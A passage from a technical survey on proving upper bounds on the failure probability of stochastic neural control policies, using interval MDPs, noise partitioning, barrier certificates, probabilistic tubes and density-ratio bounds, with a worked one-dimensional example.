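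log pⱼ(z) ≤ log pⱼ(c) + (zⱼ − cⱼ) − Σᵢ pᵢ(c)(zᵢ − cᵢ)

Here the sum includes j. The right-hand side is linear in the logits, so one program can maximize it over the region. A second program gives a lower bound on pⱼ, using the identity 1/pⱼ = 1 + Σ_{i≠j} exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). Each exponential lies below the chord that joins its endpoints, so replacing each exponential with its chord and maximizing the result gives an upper bound on 1/pⱼ. In the three-action example, with the tangent taken at s = 0.5, the two programs give the exact interval. In general some error remains, but it shrinks as the region gets smaller.

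### Splitting regions

If the policy's action probabilities vary widely across a region, even exact intervals are wide. Bacci and Parker therefore define the spread of a region as the width of its widest action-probability interval, and split the region until each part has a spread below a chosen threshold.

To decide where to split a region, the method samples 1,000 states in it and runs the network on each. For every direction in the template, it finds the cut that best separates states with a high probability of a given action from states with a low one, measured by cross-entropy. It then cuts along the direction with the best score. A minimum size prevents very thin slices. If the sampled probabilities already vary by more than the threshold, the method splits the region without running the slower integer programs. The samples only guide the splitting, and the final intervals come from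 the integer programs, so a poor sample makes the analysis slower or less precise but not unsound.

A lower threshold gives a more accurate model but many more regions. On a toy example with a Gaussian-shaped probability surface, Bacci found that the number of abstract states grew exponentially as the threshold fell.

The threshold limits the absolute width of a probability interval, which is a weak criterion when failure is rare. In the two-action example, the action probabilities vary by just under 0.1 across the initial region [−0.1, 0.1], and by less across its successors, which are the same region shifted left or right. A threshold of 0.1, the lowest in the 2022 experiments, would therefore cause no splits. After seven pushes to the right, the region is [0.6, 0.8] and the probability of another push to the right lies between 0.168 and 0.231. This interval is only 0.063 wide, but its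 upper end is 38% higher than its lower end, and such errors multiply along a path. A threshold on the ratio of the two ends would suit rare failures better.

### Solving the interval model

The regions and their probability intervals form an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). At each step, the IMDP does not specify which part of a split region contains the true state or the exact probability of each action within its interval. The analysis assumes the worst case for both.

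Let V_t(R) be the bound on the probability of failing within t steps from region R. If R touches the unsafe set, V_t(R) is 1. Otherwise V₀(R) is 0, and for t ≥ 1

V_t(R) = max Σₐ pₐ V_{t−1}(Rₐ)

where Rₐ is the successor region for action a. The maximum is over the parts of R and over all probabilities pₐ that lie in their intervals and add up to one. Robust value iteration computes V₁, V₂ and so on up to the horizon.

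The inner maximum can be computed without a general optimizer by starting with every probability at its lower bound and giving the remaining probability to the successors with the highest failure bounds first, filling each up to its upper bound. Suppose three actions have probability intervals [0.2, 0.5], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.4], and their successors have failure bounds of 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The lower bounds add up to 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, the first action takes 0.3 and the second takes 0.1. The result is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24. Using all three upper bounds would give 0.26, but they add up to 1.5, so the probabilities cannot all reach them at once.

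Bacci and Parker's main theorem is that V_T(R) is at least the true failure probability from every state in R. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At zero steps, the bound holds because any region containing an unsafe state intersects the unsafe set. For t steps, the policy's actual probabilities at any state x in R lie in the intervals of the part that contains x and add up to one, so the maximum is taken over a set that includes them. Each action takes x to a state inside the corresponding successor region, where the bound for t − 1 steps holds by the induction hypothesis. V_t(R) is therefore at least the true failure probability from x.

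The published proof sets every probability to its upper bound. These bounds can add up to more than one, so they are not always a valid choice in the IMDP. The proof works if it uses the policy's actual probabilities instead, so the theorem still holds.

In the two-action example, the results over nine steps are as follows.

| Initial abstract states | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
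| One, [−0.1, 0.1] | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two of width 0.1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ten of width 0.02 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exact value from the worst state, x = 0.1 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

With a single initial region, the bound is 21 times too high. It uses the highest probability in each region. It also counts nine pushes to the left as a failure because the region then touches −1, even though no single starting state can fail both ways within nine steps.

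The largest possible value in the IMDP is an upper bound on the failure probability, but the value under the most favorable probabilities is not a lower bound, because the analysis still uses the worst part of each region. A large upper bound therefore doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

### Results on three benchmarks

Bacci and Parker tested the method on policies trained with PPO for three simulated tasks. In the first, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car that can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared follows another car driving at a constant 28 metres per second. The third is an inverted pendulum that the policy can push left, push right or leave alone. The horizons were 20, 7 and 6 steps respectively, typically the longest the method could handle within three hours on a four-core computer.

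The table shows selected results. "Merging" means the method reuses an earlier region when a new one lies entirely inside it.

| Task | Regions | Spread threshold | Merging | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, large initial set | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
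| | Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| | Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| | Custom | 0.33 | Yes | 0.47 | 70 |
| | Custom | 0.33 | No | 0.038 | 113 |
| Pendulum | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |
| | Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 0.057 | 69 |

For the ball, the bound ranges from 0 to 0.63 with the same policy and initial states, so the variation comes entirely from the analysis. The rectangles were too coarse. Some grew large enough to contain most of the other states the agent visited, and they eventually overlapped the unsafe set. With a smaller set of initial states, rectangles also gave a bound of zero, in about a minute.

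Unless the software rounded very small probabilities down, the failure probability of zero means that no sequence of 20 actions leads to failure, so any other policy would have passed the same test.

In the cruise-control task, the bounds were lower with octagons than with rectangles in most configurations, and octagons produced smaller models. The custom regions, designed to follow the policy's decision boundaries, did no better than octagons, and much worse with merging. The authors suspect that these regions group large areas of the state space that eventually overlap the unsafe set.

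The lowest cruise-control bound, 0.031, covers only seven steps. The initial states include gaps as small as 3 metres and speeds up to 32 metres per second. If these two extremes can occur together, the following car approaches at 4 metres per second and needs 8 metres to match the other car's speed, even with constant braking, so a collision is certain under any policy if the horizon is long enough. The low bound therefore reflects the short horizon at least as much as the policy's skill.

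### Growth and merging

With m actions and T steps, there are mᵀ action sequences. That gives 128 for the cruise-control task, 729 for the pendulum, and about a million for the ball. Three actions over 20 steps would give about 3.5 billion. Splitting a region adds to the growth, because each part has its own successors. Most of the runtime in the 2022 experiments went into building the model, not solving it.

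Merging regions can slow this growth. In the two-action example, the order of the pushes doesn't matter, so the 512 sequences after nine steps lead to only ten distinct regions, and after t steps there are at most t + 1. Merging identical regions loses nothing, so the horizon could be 50 or 5,000 steps.

This depends on the simple dynamics. If the system also damped its motion, so that x' = 0.9x + 0.1a, pushing right and then left from zero would lead to −0.01, while pushing left and then right would lead to 0.01. If the system started from an interval instead of a point, the two results would overlap without coinciding. The analyst would then have to keep both regions or enclose them in a larger one, which adds states that the system can't reach from that interval.

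Bacci and Parker merge only when an earlier region contains the new one. The theorem still holds, because it allows any successor region that contains the true next state. But the larger region has wider probability intervals and may lead to failures that the smaller one avoids. For cruise control with octagons and a threshold of 0.33, merging reduced the number of polyhedra from 7,609 to 1,415 and the runtime from 152 to 60 minutes, but raised the bound from 0.031 to 0.078. With rectangles and a threshold of 0.5, merging raised the bound from 0.17 to 0.62. For the pendulum, it reduced the number of polyhedra from 5,436 to 1,494 without changing the bound, but saved no time.

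An analyst can limit the loss by merging only regions of similar size, or by merging freely at first and then separating only the regions that contribute most to the failure bound.

### Dropping rare actions

Truncation also works for softmax policies. If an action's probability is below some small threshold everywhere in a region, the analyst can drop its branch and count its probability as failure, which in the IMDP means redirecting the branch to the failure state. If the dropped actions have a total probability of at most δ at every step, they add at most Tδ to the failure bound over T steps, as truncated Gaussian tails do.

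If the analyst can drop two of three actions at 40 of 50 steps, at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of the 7 × 10²³ action sequences remain.

Dropping unlikely actions requires a confident policy, however. For a failure budget of 10⁻⁶ over 50 steps, the dropped probability can be at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ per step. With two actions, the logits must then differ by at least 17.7. A budget of 10⁻³ requires a difference of 10.8. Softmax probabilities fall exponentially with the logit difference, so each tenfold reduction in the budget adds 2.3 to the required difference. Gaussian tails fall faster, exponentially with the square of the distance from the mean. In the two-action example, the logits differ by less than 2 in every safe state, so both actions have probability above 0.119 and neither can be dropped.

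Near the boundary between two preferred actions, both are likely and the tree has to branch, but the analyst may still be able to drop whole paths. The product of the upper bounds on the action probabilities along a path is an upper bound on the probability that the policy follows it. Once this product is small enough, the analyst can stop exploring the path and count the product towards the failure probability. The number of abandoned paths still matters, because a million paths with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each add up to a probability of 1.

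The designer can also change the sampler to set probabilities below a cutoff to zero and rescale the rest. This is the discrete counterpart of a truncated-normal policy, and the removed actions no longer count towards the failure probability. The sure reachable set then depends on the trained weights, because the network determines which actions remain. In a region where an action's probability may be on either side of the cutoff, the analysis has to keep the action.

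### Training the policy on regions

Yang and colleagues change the training so that the verifier does not have to bound the softmax. They divide the continuous state space into finitely many regions, called decision units, and train the network on the units instead of on individual states. Every state in a unit gets the same action probabilities, so running the network once per unit gives them exactly. Verification needs no integer programs, and the size and architecture of the network hardly affect it.

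The resulting model is an ordinary Markov decision process. Some uncertainty remains because a successor region may overlap several units with different action probabilities. The method reuses abstract states based on the units, which limits the growth of the model. Model checking gives two types of upper bound on the failure probability. Yang and colleagues report tighter bounds over longer horizons, with less effort, than the previous state of the art.

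In the two-action example, units of width 0.1 with edges at multiples of 0.1 would map exactly onto one another, so the model would need neither probability intervals nor enlarged regions. In most systems, units don't map onto one another this exactly. The policy must also act identically throughout a unit, which may hurt performance if the units are large, while small units become numerous in high dimensions. Because the method depends on how the policy was trained, it can't verify an existing softmax network as it stands.

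### Exact answers for discrete states

If the environment itself has finitely many states, no abstraction is necessary. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from an initial state, query the network for its action probabilities, and add every state that an action with positive probability can reach. They repeat this until no new states appear. The probability of moving from s to s' is then

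Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s'|s, a)

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a and P(s'|s, a) is the environment's probability of the resulting transition. The model checker Storm analyses the finished Markov chain, over either a fixed or an unlimited horizon. The method treats the network as a black box, so its size matters little, but the policy must not have memory, and both states and actions must be discrete.

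Gross and Spieker compared the sampled policy with a controller that always takes the most probable action. They tested PPO policies in three small games: Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road; Crazy Climber, where a climber avoids falling objects; and Avoidance, where an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Property | Result, top action | Result, sampled | States, top action | States, sampled | Time, top action | Time, sampled |
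|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 123 | 496 | 2.5 s | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 | 40,960 | 146 s | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 | 15,625 | 1.5 s | 1,325 s |

In Crazy Climber, the deterministic controller never collides, while the sampled policy is certain to collide eventually. However, this property has no time limit, so any chance of collision that keeps recurring makes an eventual collision certain. The policy earned an average reward of 76 during training, at one point per level climbed, which suggests that collisions are infrequent. The probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps would be more informative.

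The state counts also confirm that a softmax policy's sure reachable set does not depend on its weights. As a baseline, Gross and Spieker built each of the three games with all actions available and no policy, and in every game this baseline had exactly as many states as the sampled policy could reach. The action probabilities did change the worst-case collision probability in Avoidance, which was 1 for the baseline and 0.84 for the sampled policy.

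### Random transitions are a different problem

The predicate-abstraction method of Vinzent and colleagues also combines neural policies with probabilities, and unlike the region-based methods above, it covers an unlimited horizon. It groups states by which of a list of linear conditions they satisfy, and adds conditions when the resulting model contains a path to failure that the real system can't follow. It gives lower and upper bounds on the failure probability, which were 0.37 and 0.41 for one policy that stacks four blocks. It completed the analysis on 16 of 32 benchmark instances within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

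However, randomness in this framework comes only from the environment, for example when a block falls onto the table, and not from the policy. Moving the choice of action into the environment would not be enough to represent a sampled policy, because the method assumes a fixed probability for each outcome of an operation, whereas softmax probabilities change from state to state. Extending the method to sampled actions would require interval probabilities like those of the IMDP and a way to check failure paths whose probability depends on the exact states they pass through.

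## Bounds that integrate over the whole action distribution

A Gaussian policy has too many actions for each to get its own branch, but the recursion behind the softmax analysis still works if an integral replaces the sum. Let V_t(x) be the probability of failing within t steps from state x. It is 1 if x is unsafe. Otherwise V₀(x) = 0 and, for t ≥ 1,

V_t(x) = E[V_{t−1}(x')]

where the expectation is over the noise ξ in the next action. Every sample counts in proportion to its probability and to the harm it does, so an extreme but harmless sample adds almost nothing.

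Truncation approximates this recursion crudely, replacing V by 1 for every sample in the tails and by its worst value for every other sample. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) show in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that two more precise families of methods, finite abstractions and barrier certificates, also approximate the recursion. They also prove that if the controller observes the full state, some deterministic policy is at least as safe as any policy that samples its actions.

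### Transition probabilities between regions

A finite abstraction divides the safe set into a grid of regions and bounds the probability of moving from each region to every other. Let μ be the mean of the next state and s its standard deviation, which in the one-dimensional example are 0.9x and 0.1σ. The probability of landing in a target region [c, d] is

Φ((d − μ)/s) − Φ((c − μ)/s)

A network verifier gives ranges for μ and s over the source region, and the analyst needs the largest and smallest values of this expression over those ranges. For any fixed s, the probability is highest when μ is closest to the midpoint of the target and lowest when μ is farthest from it.

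The effect of the noise s on the probability of reaching the target depends on whether μ lies in the target. If it does, more noise lowers this probability, so the smallest s gives the maximum. If μ lies outside, more noise first raises the probability and then lowers it. With A and B as the distances from μ to the near and far edges of the target, the maximum is at s² = (B² − A²)/(2 ln(B/A)), or at the nearest allowed value of s if this one is out of range. The minimum is always at one end of the range of s.

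All states outside the grid form a single unsafe state that the system never leaves, and the probability in the tails of the action distribution goes to this state. In the example, the probability of crossing the upper limit is 1 − Φ((1 − μ)/s), which is at most 1 − Φ(z) throughout a region exactly when μ + zs ≤ 1 there. As with truncation, the verifier should bound μ + zs as a single output.

The table shows one step from the region [0.8, 0.9] with σ = 0.5 and no clipping, so μ ranges over [0.72, 0.81] and s is 0.05. The last column uses a different method, described below.

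| Next region | Exact probability range | Range from noise cells |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0.6] | 0.00001 to 0.008 | 0.00001 to 0.008 |
| [0.6, 0.7] | 0.014 to 0.336 | 0.006 to 0.345 |
| [0.7, 0.8] | 0.407 to 0.683 | 0.076 to 0.931 |
| [0.8, 0.9] | 0.055 to 0.543 | 0.019 to 0.579 |
| [0.9, 1] | 0.0002 to 0.0359 | 0.0001 to 0.0359 |
| Unsafe | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Truncation at k = 5.61 is inconclusive from this region because the truncated action set can move the state to 1.09. The transition bound instead gives a probability of transitioning to the unsafe set of at most 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ from this region and below 10⁻⁷³ from [0, 0.1]. In effect, the bound gives each region its own k, the number of standard deviations between that region and the unsafe set.

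These intervals define an interval Markov decision process like the one for softmax policies, and the same value iteration bounds the failure probability over T steps. The accuracy depends heavily on the width of the grid regions. Laurenti and Lahijanian give the example of a random walk with steps of standard deviation 0.1, starting within 0.25 of zero, that has to stay in [−1, 1] for ten steps. The failure bound is 0.244 with regions of width 0.1 and 0.025 with regions of width 0.02. The true value from the worst starting point is about 0.011, estimated using the reflection principle with a standard correction for discrete steps. The coarse grid gives a loose bound because the analysis lets the state move to the worst point of its region at every step, and each region is as wide as one standard deviation of the noise.

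Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the bound converges to the true failure probability as the grid gets finer, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the state dimension. The proof also assumes that transition probabilities vary smoothly with the current state, which policy noise often violates. For a vehicle whose action changes only its velocity, the next position is a fixed function of the current state, so the probability of landing in a given region can jump to zero as the current position changes. The point masses of a clipped Gaussian cause similar jumps. The bounds remain sound in both cases, but the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

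### Splitting the noise into cells

The normal distribution function gives transition probabilities directly only when the noise enters the next state in a simple way. Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning*, avoid this restriction by dividing the noise instead of integrating over the next state. They split the set of all noise values into cells of known probability and compute where each cell can take the source region. Then:

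- The probability of reaching a target is at most the total probability of the cells whose image touches the target.
- It is at least the total probability of the cells whose image lies entirely inside the target.

The proof fixes a state x and writes the transition probability as a sum over cells. Each term is at most the cell's probability, and is zero if the cell's image misses the target. The argument works for any noise distribution and any dynamics for which the analyst can enclose the image of a set, including dynamics that are nonlinear in the action.

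This generality makes the intervals wider. In the table, the upper bound for [0.7, 0.8] rises from 0.683 to 0.931 because it uses the most favourable starting state for each noise value separately, whereas the true probability uses the same starting state for all of them. A smaller source region reduces the difference, but more noise cells would not, because the last column already uses the best cut points that Skovbekk and colleagues derive for additive noise. For a fixed target, these divide each noise component into three intervals. The outermost intervals are unbounded, so no bounded grid can contain their images, and the upper bound counts all their probability as a move to the unsafe state.

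The analyst can also drop the grid and treat each cell as a branch, as if it were a softmax action. A natural choice is a series of shells around the mean, such as |ξ| ≤ 3, then 3 < |ξ| ≤ 6, with the rest going straight to failure. Truncation is the case of a single shell. With a tail mass of δ, and as long as the shell's reachable sets stay safe, the failure bound satisfies

V_t = δ + (1 − δ)V_{t−1}, with V₀ = 0

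which gives V_T = 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, the same bound as before.

Adding one more shell proves that the example with σ = 0.2 meets a failure budget of 10⁻⁶ over 50 steps, which truncation could not prove. Splitting the noise at 3 and 6 standard deviations gives an inner shell with probability 0.9973, an outer shell with probability 0.0027, and a tail with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the state is within r of zero, it stays within 0.9r + 0.06 after an inner sample and within 0.9r + 0.12 after an outer one. Inner samples alone never move it more than 0.6 from zero. For the state to reach 1, at least 11 of the 50 samples must fall in the outer shell, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The tail adds 10⁻⁷ over the 50 steps, so the total is well within the budget.

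Two shells over 50 steps produce about 10¹⁵ branches, but most of them are nearly identical. Rounding r up to the next multiple of 0.01 leaves at most 100 safe regions and barely changes the bound. In higher dimensions, the regions don't nest this neatly, and merging them loses more precision.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the cells adaptively in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. They consider a single pass through a network with Gaussian input and bound the probability that the output satisfies a linear constraint. Their method repeatedly takes the undecided box with the highest probability, samples points in it, and fits a regression tree that splits the box near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. A network verifier then classifies each piece. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability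 of safety, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound.

The method starts from a bounded box that holds, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. The bounds remain sound because the probability outside the box is never counted as safe. But if a closed-loop analysis left out 10⁻⁵ at every step, it would add 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the bound on the failure probability over 50 steps. Adapting the method to policy noise with a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁶ would therefore require a much larger starting box.

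### Barrier certificates

Regions and cells both multiply quickly. A barrier certificate avoids following the system through time by using one function B of the state, which has to meet these conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere, and B(x) ≥ 1 in the unsafe set.
- From every safe state x, E[B(x')] ≤ B(x) + β for some constant β ≥ 0.

If B is at most η on the initial states, the failure probability over T steps is at most η + βT. To see why, suppose the state freezes as soon as it becomes unsafe. The expected value of B then starts at no more than η and rises by at most β per step, so it is at most η + βT after T steps. B is never negative and is at least 1 in every run that has failed by then, so the probability of failure is at most the expected value of B.

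The expectation covers the entire Gaussian, so no tail probability needs to be added separately. In the example, B(x) = x² gives E[B(x')] = 0.81x² + 0.01σ², so the condition holds with β = 0.01σ². For σ = 0.2, this implies that the failure probability is at most 0.03, and functions that grow exponentially with |x| give much tighter bounds. However, B cannot grow arbitrarily fast, because the expectation is infinite for B(x) = exp(x²/(2s²)), where s is the standard deviation of the next state.

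When β = 0, B is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value, so the bound holds for every horizon. If the safe set is bounded and the Gaussian noise does not shrink to zero, the system eventually fails with probability 1, so no such B can have η below 1.

Barriers are weak because a single β has to cover the worst safe state. The seemingly tightest barrier, with B equal to 1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, has a β of about 0.5 in the random walk of Laurenti and Lahijanian, because a state at the edge of the safe set leaves it with a probability of about one half. The resulting bound over ten steps is worthless. A fourth-degree polynomial, found by optimization, gives a failure bound of 0.1725, which is tighter than the coarse grid's 0.244 but far from the fine grid's 0.025. Even barriers built from neural networks or high-degree polynomials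 stayed far from the true probability on this problem, and they have no general convergence guarantee.

The barrier method has the advantage of solving only one optimization problem, whereas the grid method solves a linear program for every region at every step. The barrier problem is convex for some polynomial systems, but a neural policy generally makes it nonconvex. Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that the two methods are complementary, and list combining them and scaling either to many dimensions as open problems.

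### Expectations over unbounded noise

If B is itself a neural network, E[B(x')] has no closed form. *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) bounds it by dividing the noise into cells, multiplying each cell's probability by the highest value B can take after noise from that cell, and summing the products. The paper's certificate is for reach-avoid tasks, in which the system must reach a target set before it enters the unsafe set. The certificate must be at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe states, and its expected value must fall by some fixed amount at every step until the system reaches the target. The task then succeeds with probability at least ρ, with no time limit. This guarantee is compatible with eventual failure because it doesn't cover what happens after the system reaches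 the target.

One network supplies a candidate certificate, and a verifier checks it on a grid of states. Lipschitz constants, which bound how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input, extend the check to the states in between. Badings and colleagues mainly contribute tighter Lipschitz bounds and a grid that gets finer only where a check fails, and they report proving higher success probabilities in less time than earlier methods. However, they assume that the noise is bounded, so their theorem covers a truncated-normal policy but not a Gaussian one.

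Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, do allow unbounded noise. Their method for bounded noise multiplies the volume of each cell by the highest value of the certificate there, and this fails when a cell has infinite volume. They therefore apply the probability integral transform. If a random number ξ has the continuous distribution function F, then F(ξ) is uniform between 0 and 1. For Gaussian noise the expectation becomes

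E[B(x')] = ∫₀¹ B(next state when ξ = Φ⁻¹(u)) du

and the analyst can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal cells. The average of the highest values of B over the cells is an upper bound on the expectation.

After the transform, the outermost cells still contain the tails. With 1,000 equal cells, the last one covers every ξ above 3.09, and with a million, every ξ above 4.75. The bound is finite only if B is bounded over all the states that such noise can produce. If B is capped at 1, the two outermost of N cells can add as much as 2/N to the bound at each step. With 1,000 cells and 50 steps, that is 0.1 in total, so equal cells are a poor choice when failures are rare. Unequal cells that are very thin near 0 and 1 serve the same purpose as shells.

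Ansaripour and colleagues also assume that the noise components are independent, which is usually true of policy noise. (Correlated Gaussian components are linear combinations of independent ones.) The dynamics and the policy must be Lipschitz continuous, the state space must be closed and bounded, and there must be a limit on how far the state can move in one step. Additive Gaussian noise violates the step limit, so the theorem does not apply to the raw example. A clipped or squashed policy satisfies the limit whenever bounded actions produce bounded steps, even though ξ remains unbounded.

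Their certificate proves that with probability one the system eventually enters a chosen region and stays there, rather than that the probability of failure is small. The system may leave the region several times first. Each time the certificate's value falls to a low level, the probability of leaving the region again is at most some p < 1, so the probability of N such departures is at most pᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows.

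Both methods assume a deterministic policy, so to apply them to a sampled one, the analyst has to treat ξ as process noise. If σ varies with the state, the same ξ shifts the action by different amounts at nearby states, and the difference grows without limit as |ξ| does. But the certificate only requires the average difference, and the average of |ξ| is about 0.8. The proofs would probably still work with this change, but someone would have to write them out.

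### Tubes around the noise-free trajectory

Concentration bounds use the fact that independent noise mostly cancels. They compare the random trajectory with the noise-free one from the same starting point, and bound the distance between them. A random vector X is sub-Gaussian with parameter ϑ if its mean is zero and, for every unit vector ℓ and every number λ,

E[exp(λ ℓ·X)] ≤ exp(λ²ϑ²/2)

A Gaussian with standard deviation ϑ in every direction satisfies this condition with equality, and any bounded zero-mean noise satisfies it for some ϑ.

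The one-dimensional linear case shows how the noise adds up. If each step multiplies the distance between two trajectories by L and adds noise w, then after t steps the deviation is the sum of the terms Lⁱw, one for each of the last t noise samples. Because the samples are independent, the expectation of the exponential of the sum is a product, and

E[exp(λ · deviation)] ≤ exp(λ²Ψ/2), where Ψ = ϑ²(1 + L² + … + L²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

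Applying Markov's inequality to the exponential and choosing the λ that gives the tightest bound shows that the deviation exceeds r in either direction with probability at most 2 exp(−r²/(2Ψ)).

The radius therefore grows with the square root of a sum of squares, while the worst case adds the magnitudes. For L = 0.9 over a long horizon, the worst case is 10 times the noise of one step, but the square root is only 2.3 times that noise.

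Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, state the general version. For nonlinear dynamics in n dimensions with Lipschitz constant L, the deviation at any one time step is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√(Ψ · (n ln(1/(1 − c²)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) / c²)

for any c between 0 and 1. Older bounds came from the mean squared deviation alone and grew as √(1/δ). For δ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ that means about 7,000 standard deviations, compared with about 6.3 from the new formula in one dimension.

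By the union bound, the example needs this δ to keep the total failure probability over 50 steps within 10⁻⁶. With σ = 0.2, the radius is at most 0.29. The noise-free state never leaves [−0.1, 0.1], so the tube stays within 0.39 of zero, whereas the truncated reachable sets extend beyond 1.

An analyst can also shrink the safe set by the tube's radius instead of enlarging the noise-free reachable set by that amount. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Chen and Jafarpour, 2024) calls this set erosion. In the example, the analyst would have to show that the noise-free system keeps |x| below 0.71. This is a standard deterministic verification problem, so existing verifiers for neural control loops can handle most of the analysis.

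The union bound can be loose over long horizons, and it does not work in continuous time. Liu and colleagues therefore construct a tube that holds for the whole trajectory at once, using a generalized martingale built from exponentials like the one above. For systems in which the distance between any two trajectories shrinks, they combine this method with the union bound to tighten the tube.

The tube's radius depends heavily on L. The example's closed loop has L = 0.9 because the policy pushes the state back towards zero. An analyst who knows only that the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, and not which way the policy pushes the state, has to use L = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The radius after 50 steps is then about 32 instead of 0.29. The method needs a Lipschitz bound for the closed loop as a whole, which is hard to compute for large networks.

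Clipping and squashing do not make the noise harder to bound. Neither function increases the distance between two numbers, so the resulting action minus its mean is sub-Gaussian with parameter at most σ, by a standard result on such functions of Gaussian variables. The noise-free system must then use the mean of the clipped or squashed action instead of clip(m) or tanh(m). The noise distribution also varies with the state, and the proof would have to allow for this, as it would for a state-dependent σ.

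### Bounds from the density ratio to a safe policy

All of these methods need a model of the dynamics. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, do without one by comparing the policy with a base policy that has already proved safe in tests. Suppose the new policy's density is at most α times the base policy's density for every action in every state. The probability density of a trajectory is a product of the initial density, the policy's densities and the environment's transition densities. Only the policy's densities differ, so no trajectory becomes more than αᵀ times as likely. Adding up over all unsafe trajectories gives

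new failure probability ≤ αᵀ × base failure probability

Gaussian tails get in the way here too. If two Gaussians have the same standard deviation but different means, the ratio of their densities grows without limit in the direction of the new mean, and no finite α exists. Cloete and colleagues solve this by requiring the new policy to have a strictly smaller standard deviation in every action dimension. Its tails then fall faster than the base policy's, and the ratio has a maximum. For one dimension, with means m and m₀ and standard deviations σ < σ₀, it is

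(σ₀/σ) · exp((m − m₀)² / (2(σ₀² − σ²)))

For several independent components, α must be at least the product of these terms. At each step, the method replaces the desired policy with the closest Gaussian, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that meets the limit. This is a convex problem that takes milliseconds to solve. Passing both actions through the same tanh function leaves the ratio unchanged, so the bound also applies to squashed policies.

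The factor αᵀ loosens the bound severely. For a small shift of the mean in one dimension, the smallest possible α is about exp(shift/σ₀), so moving the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of 50 steps multiplies the failure bound by about 150. Cutting σ by 10% without moving the mean multiplies it by 194, even though less noise makes the example system safer. The bound does not use the system's dynamics, so it cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

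Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that must reach a goal while avoiding a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave a failure bound of 0.009. To keep αᵀ small, they made the agent choose actions less often and limited episodes to 21 steps. The bound still reached 1 at α ≈ 1.25, while failure estimates from 1,000 test runs stayed around 0.025. At α = 1.12 the bound was 0.1, and the agent finished its successful runs only about 2% faster.

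The base bound is statistical. It holds only with high confidence, and it applies to starting states drawn at random rather than to the worst one. If N test runs are all safe, they support an upper bound of ε on the failure probability with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. At the paper's confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁷, a bound of 10⁻⁶ would take about 16 million runs without a failure.

Density ratios work much better for policies that differ only in their tails. Truncating a Gaussian to within k standard deviations of its mean raises its density there by a factor of 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the probability the Gaussian puts outside that interval, and reduces it to zero elsewhere. Over T steps, the truncated policy is therefore at most (1 − δ)⁻ᵀ times as likely to fail as the Gaussian one, which is an increase of 14% for k = 3 and T = 50. The ratio of the Gaussian density to the truncated one is infinite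 in the tails, so an analyst bounding the Gaussian policy's failure probability from the truncated policy's has to add the tail mass.

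## The methods compared on one controlled system

The density-ratio method needs test runs of a base policy, but the other methods need little more than a calculator on the one-dimensional example. As before, x' = 0.9x + 0.1σξ, the state starts in [−0.1, 0.1], the system is unsafe when |x| ≥ 1, and the horizon is 50 steps.

### The true failure probability

The example is linear, so without actuator limits the state after t steps is exactly Gaussian. Its mean is 0.9ᵗ times the starting state, and its variance is

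(0.1σ)² · (1 + 0.81 + … + 0.81ᵗ⁻¹)

which approaches (0.1σ)²/0.19. For σ = 0.5, the standard deviation approaches 0.05/√0.19 = 0.115, so the unsafe set is 8.7 standard deviations from zero. From the worst starting point, x = 0.1, the probability of being unsafe at any particular step is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the probabilities for all 50 steps add up to about 10⁻¹⁶. For σ = 0.2, the unsafe set is almost 22 standard deviations away and the sum is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰³.

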